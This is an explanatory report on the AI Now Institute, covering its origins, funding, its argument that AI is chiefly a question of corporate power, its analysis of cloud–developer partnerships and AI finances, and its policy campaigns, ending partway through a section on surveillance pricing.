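# The AI Now Institute and its research on the power of the AI industry

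## What is the AI Now Institute, and who runs and funds it?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now lead it. Its researchers write more about the companies behind AI than about the technology. They study what those companies own, whom they employ, what they sell to governments and which laws apply to them. The institute also campaigns for binding rules on the industry, and its staff regularly testify to legislatures.

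Much of this work concerns the largest technology companies, or Big Tech, mainly Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of these models are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Kak, West and Whittaker all advised the FTC in 2021 and 2022.

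### From a White House symposium to an independent institute

AI Now began as a one-day symposium in July 2016 on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. Crawford, of Microsoft Research, and Whittaker, of Google, chaired it and organised it with the Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Economic Council. According to the institute, 100 experts attended a closed daytime workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a public evening programme.

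NYU celebrated the institute's launch on 15 November 2017. Six of its schools and centres took part, including law, business and engineering, according to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an announcement by NYU Tandon, the engineering school. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined as an outside partner. Crawford said in the announcement that "the introduction of new and powerful tools is deeply connected to power", so the theme of power was present from the start, though it only became central in later work. Both founders kept their jobs in industry, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the leader of a research group at Google.

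Whittaker held both roles until 2019. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes how news broke in March 2018 that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a US Defense Department drone surveillance programme, and how technology workers across the industry then began to organise. Whittaker was among the organisers at Google and helped lead the November 2018 walkout, in which employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (AI Now Institute, 2019), the published version of the founders' talk at the 2019 symposium, reports that Whittaker left Google that year out of alarm at the direction of the industry. It also credits AI Now's research with guiding the protests.

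Whittaker has been president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal since 2022 and remains AI Now's chief advisor. Crawford stayed at Microsoft Research, also works at the University of Southern California, and by June 2024 no longer had an active role at AI Now, according to *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Kak, a lawyer who had worked on policy at Mozilla, joined in 2019 and became co-executive director in September 2022. West started at the institute as a postdoctoral researcher.

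The institute became independent in mid-2022, and sources disagree about its legal status since then. For the first three years it worked through a fiscal sponsor, Aspiration, a non-profit in San Francisco. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that accepts donations for a project without its own tax-exempt status, keeps the project's accounts and answers to the tax authorities for its spending. In June 2025 the US tax authority recognised a new body, AI Now Institute Inc, as a public charity, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, an entry in a directory of non-profits. The institute's website still named Aspiration as sponsor that November, but a year later it described AI Now as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity under the US tax code. Sources that name Aspiration as the sponsor are therefore correct for 2022 to 2025 but out of date for 2026.

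The AI Now Institute, an independent charity, announced its first board in February 2026. The members are Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology; Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of *Empire of AI*; and Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work. The institute describes all three as longstanding advisors and supporters, so the board shares its outlook.

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute listed 21 staff, fellows and advisors, up from 14 a year earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, works on the safety of AI systems. Others cover healthcare, data centres, national security and the European Union, and the group includes a journalist in residence, Brian Merchant. They spend much of their time on public argument. In June 2026 West testified to the Senate Banking Committee, and Katie Wells, a senior fellow, testified to a House subcommittee on worker protection. In October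 the AI Now Institute co-hosted an assembly on AI where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that public officials should hold AI companies accountable.

### The annual reports of 2016 to 2019

In its NYU years the institute was best known for a yearly report on the state of AI in society. The first, in 2016, summarised the symposium. According to *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), the 2016 report's main finding was that AI had begun to unsettle accepted ideas about professional responsibility, decision-making and accountability. The 2016 recommendations were mostly about research. One was to clarify US computer crime and copyright law so that researchers could test AI systems for unfairness without fear of prosecution.

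The 2017 report was more pointed. Campolo and colleagues found that AI was already used in policing, courts, hiring and medicine, and that nobody enforced the ethical codes. They first recommended that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. They also recommended that companies test systems for bias and error before release, and publish the methods and results. Most of the report is about bias. For example, it warns that a language model trained on old text might associate "female" with "receptionist" and carry that association into hiring. One passage, on work, warns instead that software for managing staff could shift power from employees to owners while appearing neutral. Most of the ten recommendations still relied on companies and researchers to improve their own conduct.

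AI Now turned the demand for openness in government into a procedure in April 2018, with a framework for algorithmic impact assessments. The model was the environmental impact assessment, in which an agency studies and publishes the likely effects of a project before it goes ahead. The framework applied the idea to automated decision systems, software that makes or guides decisions about people:

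1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and a list of the systems it uses or plans to acquire.
2. It assesses each system itself, asking how the system might affect fairness, due process and particular communities, and how it will deal with any harm.
3. It sets out how outside researchers can examine the system, both at the start and over time.
4. It publishes this material before it acquires the system, and invites comments from the public.
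5. People who think the assessment inadequate, or the system harmful, can challenge the agency before an oversight body or a court.

The third step was the most fragile, because agencies often buy their software and a vendor can refuse inspection on the ground that the code is a trade secret. Whittaker and colleagues therefore recommended in the December 2018 report that vendors to government waive such claims. The framework also covered only the public sector, so a landlord who installed facial recognition at the door of an apartment building, as one in Brooklyn tried to do, would not have owed the tenants an assessment.

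The 2018 report's main finding was an "accountability gap" between those who build and profit from AI and those who are harmed when it goes wrong. In one of its cases, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered its risk assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. Correcting the software for statistical bias would not have helped, because the agency had chosen the result. Whittaker and colleagues attributed the gap partly to weak regulation, poor governance inside companies and "a highly concentrated AI sector". They wanted existing regulators in fields such as health and education to have the power to audit AI, and they argued against a single national AI safety body, which they thought would lack the necessary expertise in each field. They also wanted consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising law to claims about AI products.

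Four months later the institute published *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), which examined the AI workforce by gender and race, and how its composition related to bias in AI products. The study was a year-long pilot that reviewed existing work in computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. It covered more than 150 studies and reports, according to a Guardian article, *'Disastrous' lack of diversity in AI industry perpetuates bias, study finds* (Paul, 2019). Women were 18% of the authors at leading AI conferences, and men were more than 80% of AI professors. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black workers were 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft.

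These figures leave little doubt that the field was lopsided, though the company figures on race cover whole workforces and those on gender cover only AI research staff. It is harder to establish the larger thesis, which Crawford and Whittaker described that October as a feedback loop between discriminatory workplaces and skewed AI systems. A literature review can show that both exist and make a link plausible, but measuring the link would take other evidence, such as a comparison of systems that teams with different makeups had built for the same task.

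By then the founders had largely lost interest in technical fixes for bias. In their 2019 talk, they cited MiDAS, a system Michigan used to look for fraud in benefit claims. By their account, it was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. Michigan had dismissed its fraud detection staff to save money when it installed the software, and Crawford and Whittaker considered that decision as important as the code. They similarly argued that a perfectly accurate facial recognition system would still do unequal harm, because the police watch and arrest some groups more than others.

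*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) is about the tenants, students and workers who had demanded a halt to particular uses of AI. It makes twelve recommendations. The first is for regulators to ban the use of affect recognition, software that claims to read emotions from faces, in important decisions about people's lives. The second is for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until they have studied its risks and have adequate rules in place. In three years the institute had gone from asking for more research to asking for bans, and had shifted its focus from individual systems to those who buy and sell them. The 2023 and 2025 Landscape reports go further in this direction and start from the power of the companies.

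### Who pays for it

AI Now has accepted no corporate donations since it became independent, and says that foundations provide its current funding. It did have corporate funders while it was at NYU. InfluenceWatch, citing a 2024 version of AI Now's website, lists Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind among the past funders, along with foundations such as Alfred P. Sloan and Robert Wood Johnson, but gives no sums for either company. The founders also had jobs at the two companies. The title pages of the 2017 and 2018 reports list Whittaker's affiliation with Google and Crawford's with Microsoft beside their posts at AI Now.

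AI Now turned against the industry before it stopped taking the industry's money. While Google and Microsoft still employed the founders, the 2018 report called for government regulation and criticised Google over Project Maven, and *Discriminating Systems* published unflattering figures on both companies. These ties may still have softened the early work, and the reliance on voluntary steps in 2017 is consistent with that, but it is impossible to know what AI Now would have written without them.

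Grants published by foundations show part of the institute's later income. The Ford Foundation's entries also show a change in what it funded. In 2022, Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* funded work on "the ethical use and regulation of artificial intelligence technologies". From 2023, Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* was for "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, a grant of November 2025, uses the same phrase but went directly to AI Now Institute Inc rather than through Aspiration.

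The largest known grant is $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation to expand the institute's work on national security and AI, according to the foundation's announcement. The foundation's *Aspiration* page lists a smaller grant that went through the sponsor. Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, has also given the institute money, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

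| Funder | Date of grant | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | April 2022 | $170,000 | Ethical use and regulation of AI |
| Ford Foundation | March 2023, with an increase in February 2024 | $575,000 | Concentrated power in the technology industry |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | Flexible support, as AI Now builds its work on national security and geopolitics |
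| Ford Foundation | November 2025 | $367,500 | Concentrated power in the technology industry |
| MacArthur Foundation | Not given | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |
| Humanity AI | Not given | $500,000 | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government |

These six grants come to about $3.9 million, and MacArthur's $2 million is just over half of that. The total is higher, because InfluenceWatch names the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate as further supporters in June 2024 but gives no amounts. Holdings has no tax return on file for the new charity, so its total budget is unknown.

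Critics on the right regard this money as a source of influence. According to InfluenceWatch, the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, has argued that AI Now belongs to a network through which Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, seeks to "reimagine capitalism", and that groups he funded placed their people in regulatory agencies under President Biden. Omidyar founded both the Omidyar Network and Luminate, so AI Now's refusal of corporate donations does not exclude money that individuals made in technology.

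The AI Now Institute says that no funder dictates its areas of research or influences its findings, and that its funding is generally not earmarked for specific projects. Nothing in the public record contradicts the claim about findings. The institute's earlier reports also give some support to its account. AI Now was writing about a concentrated industry in 2018, several years before Ford adopted similar language, which suggests that the foundation followed the institute's agenda rather than setting it. These funders also support more than one viewpoint. MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a long-established think tank, the same $2 million in the same round, and Humanity AI also supports the Partnership on AI, whose participants include technology companies.

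The claim about earmarking is weaker. Half of the known money is for work on national security, and foundations can shape an organisation by funding some subjects and leaving others short of money, even if they don't influence any conclusions. But AI Now published a paper on the military use of commercial AI in October 2024, before MacArthur first mentioned the subject in a 2025 grant, so the money appears to have expanded work the institute had already chosen.

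## Why does AI Now say that AI is mainly a question of corporate power?

In April 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, AI Now published its first Landscape report on the state of the AI industry. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) described the concentration of economic and political power in technology companies as the core problem that AI presents. Its central claim is "There is no AI without Big Tech". Modern AI needs resources that only a handful of companies own, so anyone who builds or uses it comes to depend on those companies.

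In 2023, the AI Now Institute listed three advantages of Big Tech companies. They hold more data on people's behaviour than anyone else, and they own the computing infrastructure. Governments also treat them as national assets in a race with China, and so hesitate to restrain them. AI Now argued that start-ups, which it called "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", did little to change this because they rented servers from these companies and competed to be bought by them.

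In *Artificial Power*, the second Landscape report, published in June 2025, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) extended the thesis. They explained how Big Tech might profit whatever happened to AI, and they put more weight on the power AI gives employers, welfare agencies, immigration authorities and others who use it on people. In their view, critics should ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. "Power" here means both control over a market, which comes from owning computing and distribution, and control over people, which an organisation gains when it uses AI to make decisions about them.

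### From larger models to public subsidies

AI Now argues first that the AI market favours companies that are already large. Developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, which takes more computing power. In 2023 AI Now cited estimates of $20 million in computing to train PaLM, a Google language model, and $3 million a month to run ChatGPT. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), a Fortune article on the company's securities filing. A model costs a great deal to build and comparatively little for each further use, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows.

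Few companies can supply computing on this scale. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, which rent out computing power from very large data centres. Big Tech also controls many of the routes to customers. Microsoft sells office software, Apple makes phones, and Google could place its Gemini model in its search results without having to persuade anyone to install it.

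Developers need servers long before they have much revenue. A hyperscaler can offer both investment and servers, and earn the money back through cloud fees and a share of sales. Big Tech supplied two-thirds of investment in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to Brennan and colleagues. They argue that companies that only use AI depend on Big Tech in the same way. If a government contractor such as Deloitte already works with Google's cloud, Google's model is the easiest one for it to add.

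In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's latest model at a fraction of the computing cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day. Brennan and colleagues argue that the hyperscalers gain whether or not models become cheaper to run. If computing stays scarce, they profit from controlling the supply, and if models become more efficient, each task costs less and customers run more of them. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

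The paradox does not always occur, however. If the computing needed for a task halves, total use rises only if customers run more than twice as many tasks. The report quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in support, but he had an interest in rising demand because Microsoft needed customers for its data centres. Still, the prediction has held up well so far. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, by Tully's count.

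The last step concerns governments. By mid-2025 seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so a collapse in AI would hurt savers well outside the industry. Brennan and colleagues think this makes the industry look too big to fail, and that the public pays to keep it growing through tax exemptions and higher electricity bills. For example, utilities build power lines and plants for data centres on contracts with an average minimum term of two years, and other customers pay for them if the demand never arrives.

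### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019, according to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*. In AI Now's account, OpenAI received computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud, gave Microsoft access to its technology, and agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue and a share of future profits, up to $92 billion.

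The companies amended these terms in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its technology lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to an undisclosed total, according to a news article, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts that cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

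OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have grown even as the legal ties between the companies have loosened. The 2025 report put OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's services at more than $1 billion a year. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to its annual filing as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter it took in $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

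OpenAI also has other suppliers. It agreed to use Google's cloud in 2025, and in February 2026 it said it would buy two gigawatts of computing on Amazon's chips, while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A buyer with three rival suppliers can bargain, and OpenAI did get Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights, though AI Now could fairly reply that OpenAI has only spread its dependence over three hyperscalers. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which provides about 70% of its AI revenue, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. AI Now's own phrase for the newer deals, "mutual dependence", fits these facts better than the image of barnacles.

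### Indiana's tax exemption

Indiana is one of at least 32 states that subsidise data centres. A law of 2019 exempts them from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years, while other residents pay 7%. A local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would have a yearly power bill of $492.6 million. The AI Now Institute calculated the lost tax from these figures:

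- $492.6 million × 7% = about $34.5 million a year
- $34.5 million × 50 years = about $1.7 billion

The arithmetic is right, but it holds the power bill constant for 50 years and counts a dollar in the 2070s the same as a dollar today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the lost tax is worth about $630 million now. But the calculation leaves out the exemption on equipment, which is probably large, because Tully says chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Amazon's new campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, could also use twice as much power as the example.

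It matters more whether the company would have built in Indiana without the exemption. If it would have gone elsewhere, the state lost no tax by granting the exemption. Brennan and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Meta's $10 billion project in Louisiana was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption, but the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites could not think of a case where tax incentives had determined the choice.

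The example shows that the public bears some of the cost of AI. It is weaker evidence that governments consider the industry too big to fail, because Indiana passed its law years before the generative AI boom and states have long competed for investment in this way. A government rescue of AI companies in a downturn would be much stronger evidence.

### New competitors and the Google ruling

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most obvious challenge to the claim that there is no AI without Big Tech. In 2023 AI Now expected start-ups to compete to be bought, but no larger company has bought either one. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News. In October Anthropic filed for a stock market listing, reportedly at a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

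AI Now was wrong about who would own these companies but largely right that they would stay dependent on Big Tech. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. Anthropic is somewhat less dependent on them because it also rents computing from SpaceX and has begun to buy some of its own chips. If the two AI developers keep growing, the group of dominant companies will be larger but still small. That would support a claim about corporate power in general better than one about Big Tech in particular.

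Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for AI Now. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and owes little to the five US companies. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest US models. Brennan and colleagues responded to DeepSeek in 2025 by saying that work at the frontier still takes enormous computing power, that demand will absorb any savings, and that many people believe DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the output of an OpenAI model. These replies support the claim about computing better than the claim about models. A business that can download a nearly equal model has less reason to accept a US developer's prices. But it still has to run the model, and will often rent the servers from a hyperscaler.

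A US court has also considered whether AI brings new competition. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *US v. Google* that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, among other remedies. In September 2025 he refused to order the sale. He treated generative AI as a new source of competition in search, from companies with the money and technology to challenge Google, and saw this as a reason for caution. He let Google keep paying other companies to make its search engine the default, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

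Three months before the ruling, Brennan and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from the same hearings. OpenAI had said it would buy Chrome if the court forced a sale, and the head of Perplexity, an AI search company, had also shown interest. AI Now took this as proof that AI start-ups could not reach large numbers of customers without Big Tech's infrastructure. Brennan and colleagues also warned that Google's hold on search gave Gemini an "unbeatable advantage", because Google could put the model in front of millions of existing users.

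OpenAI's interest in buying Chrome fits both views. OpenAI is a serious competitor if it can consider buying the world's most popular browser, and it must think distribution matters. Mehta accepted part of the concern about distribution, since his ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini as well as search. He and AI Now disagreed mainly about timing. He was willing to wait and see whether competition would grow, while AI Now expected Google to use that time to extend its monopoly to AI.

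### Is AI a bubble?

Brennan and colleagues state flatly that AI is a bubble, and write of AI companies that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." Their evidence was that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion in a year, but the figures for 2026 look very different.

| | *Artificial Power*, June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cash flow | $5.6 billion burned in a year | $3.45 billion generated in six months, after capital spending |
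| Anthropic's valuation | $61.5 billion | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, as reported for its planned listing |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion | $852 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but as Nolan explains, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares, and their value rose with the company's. The operating loss was $693 million. Without share-based pay and charitable donations, Anthropic made $1.6 billion, a margin of about 10%, and in the second quarter the margin was 19%.

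Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so Anthropic is better described as close to breaking even than as profitable. Still, it earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. The claim that no profitable use was on the horizon proved wrong in about a year.

The evidence on OpenAI is less direct and less favourable. Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook estimated that OpenAI had yearly revenue of 16 cents for each dollar of capital, compared with 37 cents for Anthropic. Some of the industry's revenue is circular. When Amazon invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys computing from Amazon, Amazon records sales that its own money may have paid for. Payments from developers to hyperscalers are therefore weaker evidence of demand than Anthropic's sales to other businesses.

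None of this settles whether AI is a bubble. In a bubble, investors pay more than later profits can justify, so even a profitable company can be overpriced. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so a price of $2 trillion would be 43 times its yearly revenue. It also has about $441 billion in computing contracts that it cannot cancel, which is more than nine years of revenue at the same rate. Anthropic can afford these contracts if its sales grow quickly, but it has to pay for them even if growth stalls.

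The bubble claim is also hard to reconcile with AI Now's claim that for Big Tech "the house always wins". If AI companies failed, the hyperscalers would lose some of their largest customers, and OpenAI already owed Microsoft $6 billion in June 2026. Brennan and colleagues concede that specialised AI data centres are hard to convert to other work. They expect Big Tech to pass much of the loss to utilities and taxpayers, but the figures in their report suggest a limit to this. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on data centres in 2025 alone, while the subsidies to Amazon tracked by the campaign group Good Jobs First total a little over $6 billion. Big Tech could survive a crash that ruined smaller companies, but would still lose a great deal of money.

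### Can AI fail and still give its owners power?

AI Now describes AI as a technology that often fails at basic tasks, invents facts and leaks private data, but also holds that it gives its owners great power. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge this apparent contradiction, and the title *Artificial Power* refers to it. They answer that companies have used AI to increase their power, but that this power is "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption".

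This works well for power over people. Michigan could act on the errors of MiDAS, its fraud detection system, because the state controlled residents' benefits. The errors made the system more harmful but did not weaken the agency. In such cases, however, the agency already has most of the power, and AI is a cheap way to use it on many people at once.

In the market, the answer holds only for a time. While investors believe in AI, a company can use their money to build data centres, hire lobbyists and win tax exemptions even if its products are poor, but eventually customers have to pay. When Anthropic filed for its listing, it had 11,900 business customers that each spent more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Some may have bought out of fear of falling behind, as AI Now suggests many businesses do, but that is unlikely to explain growth on this scale. It is more plausible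 that most find the product useful.

AI Now's argument holds even if AI is useful. Brennan and colleagues call it "indisputable" that AI could help cancer research, and deny only that this requires the unrestrained growth of the hyperscalers. Anthropic's sales don't show that everyone gains, since an employer may get good value from software that its staff find intrusive or unfair. The growth in sales does undermine the bubble claim and the idea that the companies' power is inflated, but it strengthens AI Now's main thesis, because companies with paying customers are harder to dislodge than companies that depend on investors' optimism. Anyone who shares AI Now's concern therefore has less reason to wait for a crash and more reason to look at remedies such as structural separation, which would bar one company from owning both a cloud business and AI models.

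## What policies does AI Now propose, and what has come of them?

AI Now wants laws that forbid some uses of AI, make companies prove that other uses are safe, and stop cloud companies from owning AI models. Its staff have pressed for this inside a federal agency, in Congress and, increasingly, in states and cities. Congress has enacted none of the main proposals. The campaigns have been more successful at blocking proposals they oppose, such as a ban on state AI laws, though AI Now usually had many allies.

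### Advisers to the FTC

In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, brought in three people from AI Now. Whittaker became her senior advisor on AI, and Kak and West became senior advisors on AI. The FTC said they would join "an informal AI Strategy Group" and advise staff across the agency on new technology. A critical Fox News article in 2023 named two more advisors from AI Now, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur, and reported that everyone then on the institute's team page had advised the agency at some point.

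The first criticism was procedural, and came in an August 2022 audit by the agency's inspector general of its unpaid consultants and experts. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the audit found that the programme had no comprehensive system of controls and that the agency chose people inconsistently and without transparency. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022) reports that there were nine such experts and that the practice began late in the first Trump administration, before Khan expanded it. Federal rules bar these consultants from making final policy decisions, and eight Republican senators asked Khan whether the consultants had made any.

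Khan replied for the FTC that the consultants gave advice and officials made the decisions. The consultants wrote memos, helped plan briefings, summarised technical research for case teams and could question engineers at companies under investigation. They saw confidential information when their work required it, after signing nondisclosure agreements and reporting their finances to ethics staff. Kak and West were probably among them. Fox News reports that the agency rewrote their job descriptions in August 2022 to include support for enforcement cases, and Khan sent the senators amended descriptions for the whole unpaid group.

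Fox News, like the Daily Wire, alleged that progressive donors had gained influence over regulators through groups they funded. Much of its evidence about AI Now is based on timing. In April 2023 an AI Now report called for stricter rules on biometric data, such as face scans, and about a month later the FTC adopted a policy statement on the subject. A month is little time for an agency to draft and approve a policy, so the report is unlikely to have caused it. Kak's earlier advice is a more plausible influence, because biometric regulation was one of her research subjects when she joined. The strongest evidence is that the FTC credited advisers from AI Now with help on a report to Congress in 2022 and at least two web posts in 2023.

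### The inquiry into cloud companies

By April 2023 Kak and West had left the FTC and were publicly urging it to use its antitrust powers on AI. The agency had just opened a public inquiry into cloud computing, but it had reasons to examine that market that did not come from AI Now. It pointed to similar inquiries in Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and none of the eleven staff members it thanked for their work on the inquiry was from the institute.

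As an outside commenter, AI Now asked for "structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their commercial AI models (Vipra and Myers West, 2023, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*). It also asked the FTC to act against companies that tie one product to another, and to clarify whether cloud companies may train AI on the data they hold. It warned that while chips were scarce, a cloud company had reason to reserve computing power for its own models or for developers in which it had invested.

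In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies in three partnerships to provide information: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Public reports put the investments at $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion respectively. The FTC published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud companies had received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers received discounted computing but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which FTC staff called "circular spending". The investors could also see sensitive information about the developers' technology, finances and customers, and might use it to build competing products.

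Staff also listed risks to watch, including that a cloud company might limit computing for developers other than its partner. Vipra and West gave a similar warning, but this is weak evidence of influence because the worry follows directly from a supplier owning part of one of its customers.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the study, according to the FTC, but it made no finding of illegal conduct and required nothing of any company. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported releasing the facts but advised readers to skip the section on risks, or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had studied only three partnerships, in under a year. He also thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and that hasty regulation could stifle it. Ferguson became chairman days later. In April 2026 he told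 senators that the FTC would not act as a general regulator of AI unless Congress authorised it. The inquiry produced good evidence for AI Now's account of the market but did not lead to any of the remedies AI Now had asked for.

### The zero-trust agenda

In August 2023 AI Now published a programme for AI law with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies. They called it zero-trust AI governance, after a practice in computer security in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside. It had three principles:

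1. Regulators should start by vigorously enforcing the laws that already exist.
2. New laws should contain bold bright-line rules that are easy to administer.
3. Companies should have to prove that a system is not harmful at each stage of its life.

Brennan and colleagues developed these ideas in the 2025 Landscape report, proposing bans on particular uses of AI, and duties that begin when a developer collects data and continue through training, sale and use. They wanted testing done by people independent of the company. Alli Finn, who leads AI Now's partnerships work, gave the reason in October 2026 while criticising a voluntary pledge on AI and climate: "We can't trust them to grade their own homework."

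The agenda also includes making companies delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data. A fine alone lets a company keep the model and continue earning from it. The FTC had used this remedy before AI Now's advisers arrived. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent.

Deletion is much harder to apply to a foundation model. Everalbum trained its software to do one job using the photos in question, but unlawful data might be a tiny part of a large language model's training data. Deleting such a model could destroy billions of dollars of work and cut off thousands of innocent businesses that rely on it. A regulator might hesitate to order deletion, and companies would then have less reason to fear it. An order to retrain the model without the data would be easier to defend, though retraining would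 still be expensive. No order can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Structural separation, which would split cloud companies from AI developers, would go furthest, but it could slow progress on useful work. An FTC study found that partnerships with cloud companies gave developers cheap computing and a route to customers, and few other investors could have paid for OpenAI's early growth. AI Now can reply that developers could still rent servers from anyone after separation. Anthropic's planned stock market listing helps this case, since Amazon and Google could sell their shares to other investors. Gemini is a harder case because Google trains it on chips that it designs, and a forced split would give up any benefit of developing the two together.

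Critics also consider outright bans crude, because a ban stops harmless cases along with harmful ones. AI Now answers that weighing each case takes years and favours the side with more lawyers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Kak said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that society cannot rely on fines "after harms have already transpired". This is a good argument for setting rules in advance, but those rules need not be bans. The settlement also makes Meta change its designs for young users, which a regulator could have required years earlier without forbidding the product.

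### A ban on surveillance prices and wages

AI Now wants the law to ban surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data, such as a customer's location and past purchases, to estimate the most that customer would pay and sets an individual price. It also wants to ban the similar practice of using personal data to estimate the lowest wage a worker would accept. The institute co-wrote a report on both practices in February 2025, which is listed in its *Research Archives*.

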